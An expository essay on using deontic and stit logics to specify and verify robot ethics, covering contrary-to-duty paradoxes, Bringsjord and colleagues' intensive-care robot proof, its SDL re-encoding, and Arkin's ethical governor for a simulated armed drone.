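# Using formal logic to specify the moral obligations of military and assistive robots

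## Obligation as a logical operator, and what it means to check a robot against it

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Philosophers developed it to work out how statements about duties relate to one another. For instance, if you are obliged to return a friend's car by noon, you are forbidden not to, and a deontic logic has rules for proving the second statement from the first. Since the mid-2000s, computer scientists have applied these logics to machines. They write moral or legal rules as formulas, and a program checks whether a robot's actions comply with them. These robots work, or might one day work, in hospitals, homes and war.

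*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes that a robot should take only actions that can be shown to be permissible "in a human-selected deontic logic". People choose the rules that make up the robot's ethical code, and the logic determines only what follows from them, so a cruel code can be written as easily as a kind one.

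Bringsjord and colleagues preferred proof to testing because a robot can pass every trial and still fail on the next case, whereas a valid proof from true premises cannot have a false conclusion. They are right, but the guarantee then depends entirely on the premises and the choice of logic. The simplest logic of obligation breaks down in an ordinary situation, when someone fails to do what they ought to do.

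### The operators and the standard system

Deontic logic adds a few operators to ordinary logic. An operator is a symbol that turns one statement into another. Let p stand for any statement, such as "the patient gets the medicine". Then O(p) means that p is obligatory, or ought to be the case, P(p) means that p is permitted, and F(p) means that p is forbidden. Only one of the three has to be basic. Starting from O, and writing ¬ for "not", logicians define the others like this:

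- P(p) is short for ¬O(¬p). The medicine is permitted if there is no obligation to withhold it.
- F(p) is short for O(¬p). The medicine is forbidden if there is an obligation to withhold it.

One could equally start from permission and define an act as obligatory when omitting it is not permitted. An act is optional when neither doing it nor omitting it is obligatory.

Deontic logic is modeled on modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly", with obligation in place of necessity and permission in place of possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) finds this comparison in tenth-century Islamic thought. Ernst Mally made the first attempt at a symbolic system in 1926, but his system made what ought to be the case equivalent to what is the case. The modern field goes back to a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright.

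The benchmark system that grew out of von Wright's work is standard deontic logic, or SDL. It needs one more symbol, the arrow. In logic "p → q" is false only when p is true and q is false, and it is true in every other case, including every case where p is false. That last convention causes trouble later. SDL has three axioms:

1. Every tautology of ordinary logic holds.
2. O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)). If it ought to be that p leads to q, and p ought to be, then q ought to be.
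3. O(p) → ¬O(¬p). If p ought to be, then it is not the case that its opposite ought to be.

SDL also has two rules for deriving new theorems. The first, modus ponens, derives q from p and p → q. The second derives O(p) from p, but only when p is a theorem, so we cannot use it to infer that a patient who is in pain ought to be in pain. The second rule makes logical truths obligatory, which is odd but mostly harmless, and logicians keep it because it makes SDL a well-behaved modal logic.

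Axioms specify which formulas to accept. To define when an obligation is true, SDL uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. For any given world, some worlds are ideal, meaning that everything obligatory in the given world holds in them. O(p) is true in the given world if p holds in all of its ideal worlds, P(p) if p holds in at least one, and F(p) if p holds in none. SDL also requires every world to have at least one ideal world.

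In the logic of necessity, if p is necessarily true, then p is true. Deontic logic must do without the corresponding principle, because p can be obligatory and still be false. In terms of worlds, the actual world need not be among the ideal ones, and usually is not. This matters for engineering because engineers normally verify machines with logics of necessity over time, which express that something holds at every future moment or at some future moment. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, pointed out that if one writes "the car should stay in its lane" with such an operator, the formula means that the car does stay in its lane. Adding the fact that the car has left its lane produces a contradiction, so one cannot even ask what the car ought to do next.

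SDL avoids that problem but has another, because axiom 3 rules out conflicting obligations. Suppose a nurse tells a robot to wake a patient at six, a doctor tells it to let the patient sleep, and the code makes every instruction an obligation. The code then contains O(w) and O(¬w), which is a contradiction by axiom 3. Ordinary logic derives every statement from a contradiction, so a program that looks for a proof that some action is permitted will find one for any action.

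Deleting axiom 3 does not help much. The rest of SDL still lets one combine the two obligations into O(w ∧ ¬w), an obligation to wake the patient and not wake the patient. Since anything follows from a contradiction, everything becomes obligatory. Logicians have built systems that tolerate conflicts by giving up some other principle, such as the rule that combines two obligations into one. These systems lose good inferences along with the bad. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone has made conflicting promises about meeting Jones. This person also ought to visit Tom and, if they visit, ought to give him a letter. In the conflict-tolerant systems, it no longer follows that they ought to give Tom the letter, though the letter has nothing to do with Jones.

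### When someone has already failed to do what they ought

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a situation that can occur but is impossible under SDL. Bringsjord and colleagues retold it with a surgeon named Jones. Let s stand for "Jones performs the lifesaving surgery" and t for "Jones tells the patient that he is going to operate".

1. O(s). Jones ought to operate.
2. O(s → t). It ought to be that if Jones operates, he tells the patient so.
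3. ¬s → O(¬t). If Jones does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬s. Jones does not operate.

Surgeons have surely been in this position, and a colleague could describe it in these four sentences without contradicting herself. The derivation in SDL goes as follows.

5. O(s) → O(t), from line 2 by the second axiom.
6. O(t), from lines 1 and 5 by modus ponens.
7. O(¬t), from lines 3 and 4 by modus ponens.
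8. ¬O(¬t), from line 6 by the third axiom.

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. Line 3 is the sentence that SDL cannot accommodate. It is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies because another obligation has been violated.

Line 2 puts the whole conditional inside the O, while line 3 puts only its second half there. Writing both the same way removes the contradiction but makes one of the rules redundant, although in English each of the four sentences plainly adds something. If line 3 becomes O(¬s → ¬t), it follows from line 1, because Jones operates in every ideal world, so ¬s is false there, and a conditional with a false first half is always true. If line 2 becomes s → O(t), it follows from line 4 for the same reason, since s is false by line 4.

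A theorem prover can detect these problems automatically. In *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014) translated SDL into a form that the prover Hyper accepts and ran it on a version of Chisholm's case about a thief. The thief ought not to steal, but does. If he steals, he ought to be punished, and if he does not steal, he ought not to be punished. Hyper showed that the mixed formalisation was inconsistent. It also showed that each of the two uniform ones contained a redundant rule, since replacing that rule with its negation made the set inconsistent. Furbach and colleagues preferred the version with O in the second half of both conditionals, because it is consistent and implies that the thief ought to be punished. This version has a drawback they did not dwell on. Once the thief has stolen, "if he does not steal, he ought not to be punished" is true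 merely because its first half is false. "If he does not steal, he ought to be punished" is true for the same reason, so the formalisation no longer distinguishes the intended rule from its opposite.

This matters in practice for robots because they will share rooms with people who fail in their duties. Bringsjord and colleagues listed it first among the problems for their own method, which did not specify what a robot should do after an obligation had been violated. *A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure*, by Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, gives another example, using two norms from the European Union's data protection regulation. Personal data must be processed lawfully, and if they have been processed unlawfully, they must be erased. The paper adds a contractual duty to keep lawfully processed data, and the fact that some data have been processed unlawfully. Together these are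 inconsistent in SDL, so, as the paper notes, they imply, among other things, an obligation to "kill the boss".

The usual remedy is a two-place operator, O(q | p), which means that q ought to be the case given p. Logicians treat it as a unit instead of building it from O and the arrow. An early version by Bengt Hansson ranks worlds from better to worse rather than dividing them into ideal and non-ideal, and O(q | p) is true if q holds in all the best of the worlds where p holds. Something is then unconditionally obligatory if it holds in all the best worlds overall.

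Suppose the surgeon's options, from best to worst, are these: he operates and tells; he operates without telling; he neither operates nor tells; he does not operate but says that he will. In the best world he operates, so O(s) is true. Of the worlds where he operates, the best is the one where he tells, so O(t | s) is true. Of the worlds where he does not operate, the best is the one where he does not tell, so O(¬t | ¬s) is true. He does not in fact operate, so ¬s is also true. The four sentences are consistent, and none follows from the others.

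Hansson's logic gives up factual detachment, an inference that seemed beyond question. From "Jones does not operate" and "given that he does not operate, he ought not to tell", one can no longer conclude that he ought not to tell. On Hansson's account, the best world overall is still one in which Jones operates and tells, so the logic implies that he ought to tell, even when telling would be a lie. A robot using this logic would have the right rule for bad situations but could not use it to conclude what it ought to do.

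Other logicians keep factual detachment and instead reject the inference from "he ought to operate" and "given that he operates, he ought to tell" to "he ought to tell". In their logic, what someone ought to do depends on the facts as they stand. The standard objection is James Forrester's case of a man who ought not to kill his mother, but who ought to kill her gently if he does kill her. If he is in fact going to kill her, factual detachment produces an obligation to kill her gently, even though he could refrain from killing her. It is hard to accept that a person or a machine acquires such a duty just by being about to do something terrible.

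Many systems take a middle position and allow the step only once the failure is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. If the operating theatre has closed and the surgeon has gone home, the duty to keep quiet applies. This seems to me the most sensible option for a robot, though someone must still decide when a failure counts as settled. That depends on clocks, doors and people's intentions, which the logic does not cover. One practical system is the conditional logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones. When Benzmüller and colleagues ran the data protection case in it, the inconsistency disappeared and the duty to erase the data followed, as it should. They also wrote that there is no agreement on which deontic logic is best and that there won't be for a long time. SDL is now used mostly as a point of comparison, and one survey chapter, also called *Deontic Logic*, describes the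 word "standard" in SDL's name as a misnomer.

A smaller puzzle, from Alf Ross in 1941, remains in many of the replacements. If it is obligatory to post a letter, then someone posts it in every ideal world. It follows that someone posts it or burns it in every ideal world, so it is also obligatory to post or burn it. Burning the letter fulfils that second obligation. Some logicians regard the puzzle as a confusion, because burning the letter still violates the first obligation, and this violation can be derived in the logic. Others take it as a reason to drop the principle that whatever follows from something obligatory is obligatory too. The first response works for a robot only if its program checks every action against all its obligations. If a designer instead gives the robot derived obligations one at a time as separate tasks, it may burn the letter to fulfil the obligation to post or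 burn it.

### From what ought to be to what the robot ought to do

SDL does not represent agents, so O(p) means that p ought to be the case without specifying who should bring it about. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas separated four statements that a designer of self-driving cars has to keep apart: the car will change lanes (perhaps by sliding on a wet road), the car sees to it that it changes lanes, the car can change lanes, and the car ought to change lanes. No two of these are equivalent, and SDL can express only something like the last.

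Reading O as "the robot ought to bring it about that" makes some obligations impossible to express. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* gives an example. A stranger, Jane Doe, is obliged not to bring it about that your child is disciplined, and equally obliged not to bring it about that your child goes undisciplined, since neither is her business. Home-care robots will often be in her position. If O already includes the action, the only candidates for expressing her obligations are O(¬d) and O(¬¬d), which contradict each other, or ¬O(d) and ¬O(¬d), which mean only that she has no duty either way and would be just as true of a parent free to decide. The "not" has to go between the obligation and the action, so the action needs its own operator.

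The operator comes from stit logic, short for "sees to it that". The logic represents time as a tree in which the future branches at each moment, and each complete path through the tree is called a history. An action rules out some histories, so one can identify it with the set of histories it leaves open. In the basic sense, an agent sees to it that A if A is true in every history its action leaves open, regardless of what else happens or what anyone else does. A stricter version also requires that A was not already inevitable, so a robot cannot see to it that the sun rises.

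John Horty argued in *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001) that the obvious way to combine the two operators gives wrong answers. It renders "the robot ought to see to it that A" as "it ought to be that the robot sees to it that A". In his counterexample, you have five dollars and may stake them on a coin toss. You end up with ten dollars if you win, nothing if you lose, and five if you decline. The best of these three histories is the one in which you gamble and win. You therefore gamble in all the best histories, so it ought to be that you gamble, and on this rendering you ought to gamble. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion. Bartha's review of the book, also titled *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2002), added that the conclusion is doubly strange because it holds whatever the odds are. A robot built on this principle would take any risk, however bad, that could lead to the best possible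 outcome.

Horty's own definition borrows from decision theory. States are the circumstances that the agent does not control. One action dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. An action is optimal if no other available action dominates it. The agent ought to see to it that A if every optimal action guarantees A. Neither gambling nor declining dominates the other, because each does better on one outcome of the coin toss. Both are therefore optimal, and the agent has no obligation either way.

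In this example, a care robot at night can do one of two things, and the patient may be in one of two states. The numbers are values someone has assigned to the outcomes, and higher is better.

| | Patient is asleep | Patient has fallen |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes to the bedside | 8 | 6 |
| Robot stays at its charging dock | 8 | 0 |

If the patient is asleep, both actions are worth 8. If the patient has fallen, going is worth 6 and staying is worth 0. Going to the bedside therefore dominates staying and is the only optimal action. "The robot is at the bedside" is true in both cells of the upper row, so the robot ought to see to it that it is at the bedside. "The patient is unhurt" may be false in the right-hand cell of that row, so the robot has no obligation to see to it that the patient is unhurt. This seems fair, since the robot cannot guarantee it. Ross's puzzle remains unchanged. Because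 the robot is at the bedside throughout the row, it also has an obligation to be at the bedside or to have switched off the alarm.

Now suppose the visit wakes a sleeping patient, which lowers the upper left number from 8 to 5. Staying is then better in the first column and going is better in the second. Neither action dominates the other, so both are optimal and there is no longer an obligation to go. This remains true even if the 0 is replaced with minus a thousand. Dominance only compares cells within each column, so it doesn't weigh a large loss in one column against a small gain in another, or account for the chance that the patient has fallen. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) is one attempt to include these factors.

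A conditional obligation still holds. In Horty's system, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas present it, one finds what an agent ought to do given B by ignoring the histories in which B is false and then looking for the optimal actions. Given that the patient has fallen, only the right-hand column counts. Going is worth 6 there and the alternative is worth 0, so the robot ought to go, though it still has to find out that the patient has fallen.

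The method also requires columns that do not depend on what the agent does. Horty defines them as the independent choices of other agents, and in the table the patient has or has not fallen before the robot moves. Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 10* (2019), a set of course notes, repeats Horty's warning about a student who uses "I pass the exam" and "I fail it" as columns. If the student passes, slacking is worth 6 and studying 4. If the student fails, slacking is worth 2 and studying 0, so slacking dominates. The argument ignores that studying makes passing more likely. A care robot whose columns were "the patient will fall tonight" and "the patient will not" could make the same mistake. It could conclude that it should go to its charging dock because that saves battery in either case, even though offering its arm on the way to the bathroom might have prevented the fall.

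Defining obligation as what every optimal action guarantees works only if there is an optimal action. There always is one when the robot has finitely many actions, but with infinitely many there may be none, because each action may have a better one. "Every optimal action guarantees A" is then true of any A, so the robot ought to see to everything. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts (full paper with proofs)* (2019) avoids this with a definition that does not mention optimal actions. Under this definition, the robot ought to see to A if, for each action that fails to guarantee A, there is a better one that guarantees it, and every action at least as good as that better one also guarantees A.

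A more basic reservation is that each history has a single value, the same for everybody. Bartha considered this the main limitation of Horty's book, since it leaves no room for conflict between one person's good and another's. In Horty's example the bookmaker wins what the gambler loses, so if both count equally, all the outcomes are equally good. In a home, the patient, the family and whoever pays for the robot may well rank the four cells differently. Whoever assigns values to those cells has answered most of the moral question before the logic is applied.

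### Three ways of checking

Once people have settled on a code and a logic, they can check a robot against them in three ways. These differ in what they examine and what they assume.

In the scheme of Bringsjord and colleagues, a theorem prover starts from formulas that express the ethical code, general truths (if one moment is later than a second and the second later than a third, the first is later than the third) and facts about the place, such as the hospital's floor plan. It then searches for a derivation of a statement such as "this action is permitted", using only rules that a machine can verify. They checked a pair of imaginary hospital robots this way. A proof establishes that the conclusion follows from the formulas, but not that the formulas are true or that they describe the robot. If the prover finds no proof, there may be none, or the search may have been too short, so it helps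 to run a second program that searches for a countermodel, a situation in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails. Benzmüller and colleagues used both. In the data protection case, written in their preferred logic, two provers confirmed within milliseconds that the data had to be erased. For two other queries, where the provers failed, a countermodel finder showed that the conclusion did not follow. One should test the premises for consistency before anything else, because any conclusion can be derived from an inconsistent code.

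Model checking works on a description of the system's behaviour: the states it can be in and the steps between them, including what people and objects around it may do. A program searches every reachable state to see whether a property always holds. If the property fails, the program can usually produce the sequence of steps that leads to the failure, which helps engineers greatly. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas developed a model-checking algorithm for Horty's logic that determines whether a system *has* a certain obligation, given its possible actions and the values of its histories. A designer also needs to know whether the robot's controller *fulfils* that obligation, which is a separate question. Both answers apply only to the model, so if the patient can do something the model leaves out, such as unplugging the robot, the search has not covered it.

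Runtime enforcement happens while the robot is working. A component between the controller and the motors, often called an ethical governor, checks each action the controller proposes and blocks or changes it if it breaks a rule. Designers don't have to foresee every situation, and the method works even if the controller is opaque. But the governor has to decide in the time available, using current sensor readings and a prediction of what the action will do. Even with correct rules, it can make the wrong decision if the camera mistakes a blanket on the floor for a person, or a person for a blanket. Blocking also suits prohibitions better than duties. A governor that stops every forbidden movement will still let the robot stand at its dock while a patient lies on the floor, unless its designers have included standing still among the actions it checks. Designers also have to specify a fallback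 for when every available action breaks some rule.

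## Two hospital robots and a proof that their actions are permitted

In 2005 Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello encoded Horty's logic of what agents ought to do in Athena, a system in which people write proofs and a machine checks each step. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, call this an important first step towards automating such logics. In 2006 the same three researchers set out a general method for building ethical robots and illustrated it with an imagined scenario, set in 2020, involving two robots in an intensive care unit.

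### The parts of the method

Bringsjord and colleagues wanted a robot to take only permissible actions and to perform every relevant action that is obligatory for it, except where obligations tie or conflict.

The people who choose the ethical code can combine moral theories. For example, they can weigh benefits against harms when setting painkiller doses but follow strict duties on mercy killing. Before a theorem prover can use the code, the designers must also write an ontology, which lists the non-moral concepts that the rules rely on, such as patient, medication and surgical procedure.

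The method also needs a human overseer. If the prover cannot settle whether an action is permitted, the robot suspends its work and people investigate, using an interactive system such as Athena to call on automatic provers and search for countermodels. Because people have to read the proofs, the authors wanted them in natural deduction, which resembles the way mathematicians argue when they assume something, see what follows, and then drop the assumption. Many automatic provers instead use resolution, which produces proofs that hardly anyone can read.

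### The intensive care unit

Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support and should come off it gradually as her strength returns. Robot R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but suffers extreme pain that only a very expensive drug can control. Each robot can do one harmful thing. R1 can end H1's life support without human authorisation to give her organs to five people who will otherwise soon die. R2 can delay H2's medication to save money for the hospital, which is short of funds.

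Write Ought(R1, p) for "R1 ought to see to it that p" and Does(R1, p) for "R1 sees to it that p". Let *term* mean that H1's life support ends and *delay* that H2's drug comes late. The authors considered four candidate codes, which they named J, O, J\* and O\*:

- J → Ought(R1, term)
- O → Ought(R2, ¬delay)
- J\* → J, and J\* → Ought(R2, delay)
- O\* → O, and O\* → Ought(R1, ¬term)

J is a harsh utilitarian rule for R1, and J\* extends the harshness to R2. O is a common-sense rule for R2, and O\* extends the common sense to R1. The paper's English paraphrase of J\* assigns the delay to R1, but this must be a slip, since the formula has R2, as does the one Bringsjord (2006) showed in a talk, *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* Yuko Murakami, the logician who worked out the axioms for Horty's logic used in the paper, retold the example in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and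 a Sequel* (2007) and described J\* as the harsh code for both robots.

Four more formulas each label one combination of actions. One is Does(R1, ¬term) ∧ Does(R2, ¬delay) → (+!!), where (+!!) stands for the best outcome. The labels are as follows.

| | R2 delivers the drug on time | R2 delays it |
|---|---|---|
| R1 keeps life support on | +!! (best) | − (bad) |
| R1 ends life support | −! (very bad) | −!! (worst) |

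The authors then supposed each code in turn and asked whether (+!!) followed. The answer was no for J, O and J\*, and yes for O\*. The proof for O\* is short:

1. O\*, by supposition.
2. O, from line 1, because O\* includes O.
3. Ought(R2, ¬delay), from line 2 and the rule for O.
4. Ought(R1, ¬term), from line 1 and the rule for O\*.
5. Does(R2, ¬delay) and Does(R1, ¬term), from lines 3 and 4, given that the robots do what they ought.
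6. (+!!), from line 5 and the outcome formula.

From code O alone, we can derive only Ought(R2, ¬delay) and that R2 fulfils this obligation. O does not cover R1, so R1 can end life support without breaking the code, and the outcome is then −!. Under J, R1 ends life support, and under J\* both patients come to harm. A hospital could adopt both J and O, since they concern different robots, and the formulas would then yield −!, with H1 dead and H2 comfortable.

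A "no" means that the formulas do not imply the best outcome, though they may still allow it. Under O, things still go well if R1 happens to leave the machine on. The four labels also do not cover every case. In Horty's logic, a robot sees to something only if its action guarantees it, so R1 might not see to either the end or the continuation of life support. If R1 wanders off and leaves the machine to chance, none of the four formulas applies.

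Readers without Athena can repeat the proof in an ordinary prover for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", by treating the operators as functions and adding a predicate T for "is a theorem". The last rule in the list then becomes `O-star ==> T(o(r1,n(term)))`. The prover has no built-in rules for obligation, so users must supply them as axioms.

### What the choice of O\* rests on

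The proof does not depend on what the plus and minus signs mean. The prover treats (+!!) as an arbitrary name, so if someone attached it by mistake to the case where R1 ends life support and R2 delays the drug, the same procedure would select J\*. Bringsjord and colleagues deliberately used symbols instead of numbers to avoid suggesting that outcomes must be measured in utilitarian fashion. This leaves the choice of code to whoever writes the labels.

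In an example this small, O\* requires exactly the two things that define the best outcome, so the proof nearly repeats its input. A prover would be more useful for a code with hundreds of rules from several departments, where nobody could see at a glance which combinations of duties lead to harm.

The four queries also tested only whether a code leads to an outcome, whereas the authors' central proposal requires a proof that each action is permissible. Under J\*, R1 ought to end life support. Whatever is obligatory is permitted, so R1 has the required proof and may go ahead. The authors relied on the overseers to require O\*.

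The proposal works badly under O, which includes no formula about R1. To prove that an action is permitted, the prover has to derive from the formulas that there is no obligation to refrain from it. R1 can therefore prove neither that it may end life support nor that it may leave it on. It would have to suspend its work and call a human in the middle of the night, and someone would have to decide what a suspended robot should do about a patient on life support. Bringsjord and colleagues noted that a real code would classify every basic action a hospital robot can take as permissible, forbidden or obligatory. Such a code would close this gap, but it would be much longer.

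### From having a duty to doing it

Line 5 of the proof turns duties into conduct. It depends on an assumption, which Murakami's retelling lists as a "key assumption also coded":

Ought(R, Ought(R, p)) → Does(R, p)

If a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that p, then it does see to it that p. Bringsjord and colleagues called such doubled obligations stringent. They explained that being obliged to see to it that you are obliged to make a meeting is more demanding than simply being obliged to arrive on time.

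The codes contain only single obligations, so the proof also needs a step from Ought(R1, ¬term) to Ought(R1, Ought(R1, ¬term)). The paper leaves the proof of stringency to the human overseer and the interactive system. It notes that the stringency formula has the same form as the modal logic theorem that anything possibly necessary is necessary.

The semantics that Lyon and van Berkel give for Horty's logic supplies the missing step. In it, R1's choice of action does not affect which of its actions are optimal. So if Ought(R1, ¬term) is true, it is true whatever R1 does. It is therefore true whichever optimal action R1 takes, which is the condition for Ought(R1, Ought(R1, ¬term)).

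So every obligation in this logic is stringent, and the contrast in the meeting example disappears. This argument uses the basic sense of "sees to it". The stricter sense excludes anything already inevitable. In that sense, nobody can see to it that they have an obligation, because what they do at that moment doesn't affect whether they have it. No obligation would then be stringent, and the assumption would never apply.

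Together, the step and the assumption amount to Ought(R, p) → Does(R, p), meaning the robots do everything they ought to do. This does not follow from the logic. Lyon and van Berkel give the example of Jade, who is cycling to her office in London and ought to ride on the left. She can do so but chooses not to. Their logic describes her without contradiction, and her obligation is as stringent as any other. The assumption is therefore an extra claim about R1 and R2, and resemblance to a theorem of modal logic is not evidence for it.

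One can defend the assumption as a specification that engineers should build the robots to do whatever the prover derives as obligatory. The proof then establishes that if R1 and R2 comply with O\*, H1 stays on life support and H2 gets the drug on time. Compliance depends on the control software, the sensors, the drug pump and the plug, which the formulas don't describe. If a software fault makes R1 end life support under O\*, adding this fact to the premises makes them inconsistent, and the prover can then derive any statement, including that the best outcome occurs.

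### The same case in standard deontic logic

Furbach and colleagues, who used their prover Hyper to analyse the case of the thief, also ran it on the hospital example. They used SDL instead of Horty's logic because, in their view, the two are not essentially different. They wrote R1's duty under O\* as Ought(¬act(R1, term)), which means that it ought to be the case that R1 does not end life support.

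This loses a distinction that stit logic was designed to express. Bringsjord and colleagues paraphrased the original duty as requiring that H1's life be sustained, so that duty could oblige R1 to plug the machine back in after a cleaner has unplugged it. In the SDL version, R1 complies as long as it does not end life support itself. The change simplifies the outcomes, because R1 either performs the act or does not, and one of the four labels always applies.

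To test O\*, Furbach and colleagues used the program Hyper to check whether the rules of the example and the supposition that O\* is in force were consistent with the statement that some permitted world lacks the best outcome. Hyper showed that they were not. In every ideal world under O\*, R1 does not end life support and R2 does not delay the drug. The researchers had also specified that the outcome rules hold in the ideal worlds, so the best outcome holds there too. None of the other three codes passed the test. Hyper took 0.048 seconds, or about 2.6 seconds including translation into its input format. A second program, Pellet, took about 2.5 seconds.

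The test excludes ideal worlds without the best outcome, and so it proves Ought(+!!), that the best outcome ought to come about. Two descriptions of the test overstate this result. Furbach and colleagues described it as showing whether the best outcome "will come to pass". *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2015), a short version, concludes that Hyper can prove a desired outcome "is guaranteed" if a certain code is operative.

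A small countermodel shows that the best outcome can fail to occur even when O\* is in force. In the actual world of the model, O\* is in force, R2 delivers the drug on time, R1 ends life support, and the outcome is −!. In the one ideal world, R1 leaves the machine on, R2 delivers the drug, and the outcome is +!!. Every formula in the SDL encoding is true in this model, yet H1 is dead, and the code implies only that this ought not to have happened. To prove that the best outcome occurs, one would have to derive a contradiction from O\* and the plain denial of (+!!), without the word "permitted". The countermodel shows that the two are consistent, so the proof would fail.

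The SDL encoding proves less because it has no counterpart to the assumption about stringent obligations. Bringsjord and colleagues could conclude what the robots would do because they had assumed that the robots comply. Furbach and colleagues, who did not assume this, proved only what ought to happen. A better prover would not change this, because any proof about what a robot will do needs a premise about how the robot works.

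### Proof, testing and the problems the authors conceded

Bringsjord and colleagues gave several reasons for using logic, including the unreliability of testing. They argued that ethicists already state their theories in sentences and defend them by logical argument, so a machine that reasons the same way doesn't need moral concepts converted into numbers. They also pointed to the success of logic in computer science, which grew out of logic. They allowed that some other approach might work, though they could not see one. Bringsjord was blunter in the talk, saying, "Enumerative induction will get us killed." Enumerative induction is the inference from a run of successful trials to success in the next one.

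The argument is strong when the proof is about the software. A proof that a program never sends the shutdown command to a ventilator covers situations that no tester thought of. But the premises of the hospital proof describe duties and outcomes, and they involve the software only by assuming that the robots fulfil their duties. Supporting that assumption would require verifying the control program and testing the physical machine. The logical method therefore still depends on the trials its authors distrusted, at least for motors, cameras and pumps.

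The Athena encoding could verify a proof, but Lyon and van Berkel point out that it did not ensure that a search would end, construct explicit proofs by itself, or show why a search had failed. A designer who learns that code O does not secure the best outcome needs to see the situation where it fails, in which R1 ends life support. Lyon and van Berkel's own procedure always terminates and returns either a proof or a countermodel. It can also check whether a choice an agent is considering complies with its duties, which is closer to the 2006 proposal than the four queries were.

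Bringsjord and colleagues ended by conceding three problems, one of which was human wrongdoing, the problem behind Chisholm's paradox. Their two conditions on a robot's conduct suit only what they called "pristine environments", not an intensive care unit with tired staff. They were already trying to adapt logics that can handle violated obligations, and Bringsjord's group later moved to a richer calculus that also represents beliefs and intentions.

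They also worried about speed, since searching for proofs generally takes longer in a more expressive logic. They estimated that the code, the ontology and the facts about the hospital would total at most four million formulas, which they thought provers could handle fast enough. But even a single formula can take a long time to check. Deciding whether a formula is valid in stit logic with several agents is NEXPTIME-complete, which means that the worst-case running time grows at least exponentially with the formula's length. Lyon and van Berkel accept that such logical methods may not be the best choice for decisions that a machine must make quickly.

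Realistic codes need more expressive formulas than the hospital example. For Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human or allow one to come to harm, Bringsjord and colleagues sketched a formula under which every robot ought to prevent each state of affairs that injures a human. In Horty's logic, "ought" implies "can". If the formula's "ought" keeps this property, the formula implies that every robot can prevent every injury to every human. A single injury that some robot cannot prevent then makes the code inconsistent with the facts, and every action becomes provably permissible. A careful drafter would add conditions about what the robot can do, which would make the formula longer and the proof search slower.

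The authors wrote that their approach is "impotent" in domains where nobody can state a code. They recommended that engineers not build robots for life-or-death situations unless ethicists and computer scientists can express the governing principles in clear English. This is a sensible minimum. It would rule out a robot for a ward where experienced nurses decide well but cannot say what principle they follow, but it would not rule out J\*, which can be stated in one sentence of clear English.

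## An armed drone checked against the laws of war

The laws of war are closer than most moral codes to a form a machine can use, because states have written many of them down in treaties. They forbid attacks on civilians and hospitals, for example. Armies add rules of engagement, which specify when soldiers on a particular mission may use force. In 2009 Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, roboticists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, described a program that checks a simulated armed drone against both kinds of rule. They named it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The US Army Research Office supported the work.

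The governor is an example of runtime enforcement, and the researchers described it as forcing a second opinion before any lethal action. They showed in simulation how it handles particular proposals, but did not try to prove anything about the drone in advance.

### How a proposed shot gets through

The researchers divided the drone's possible responses into lethal and non-lethal ones, and classified each lethal response as ethical or unethical. They required that the drone never carry out an unethical lethal response. When the controller proposes one, the governor replaces it with the null response, so the drone does not fire, and informs the operator and the planning software, which can look for another course of action.

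This requirement has no moral content until something sorts proposals into the two sets. The governor does so with a collection of constraints, each of which is a record with several fields. The record for cultural property looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Nobody may attack cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
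| Logical form | Target discriminated AND target near a cultural landmark |

"Discriminated" means that the software has identified the target as an enemy with enough certainty. Another field gives the rule's category, such as military necessity or proportionality, and serves only to put the rules in order. The origin and descriptions let a person find out why the program blocked a shot, but the program itself does not use them.

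Constraints from the laws of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires special "two-key" permission. The rules of engagement for each mission go into short-term memory. The "active" field shows which rules are in force and lets an operator override one.

Whenever the controller proposes an attack, the software turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone", the area where the mission allows attacks. The governor then checks the following conditions in order:

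1. Someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there is a military need.
2. The software has identified the target with enough certainty. People set the required level before the mission.
3. No active prohibition applies. If the logical form of even one of them is true, the drone may not fire.
4. At least one active obligation to use force applies. If none does, the drone may not fire.
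5. The expected damage to civilians and their property is acceptable given the importance of the target.

The fourth condition is unusual because it requires that some rule oblige the drone to fire, so killing is never optional. In standard deontic logic, an act is permitted if there is no obligation to refrain from it, so a shot that met the third condition would already be permitted. In an unforeseen situation that the rules do not cover, no obligation applies and the drone holds its fire. Robot R1 in the hospital example had no such default under a code that did not mention it.

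The protection the fourth condition gives depends on how people write the obligations. One rule in the demonstration required the drone to engage enemy convoys. Every enemy convoy meets the condition under a rule that broad, so any protection has to come from the prohibitions and the damage estimate.

### Two lists instead of a logic of obligation

In the researchers' diagram of the governor, the component that applies the constraints uses deontic logic, and they cited work by Bringsjord and colleagues as an example. The prototype's logical forms are instead formulas of propositional logic, which combines plain statements with "and", "or" and "not" and has no operator for obligation. The program sorts the formulas into a list of prohibitions and a list of obligations, and a small interpreter works out which of them are true. "Prohibition" and "obligation" are only labels, and changing them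 wouldn't change the drone's behavior. The researchers said that a more sophisticated reasoning engine could replace the interpreter.

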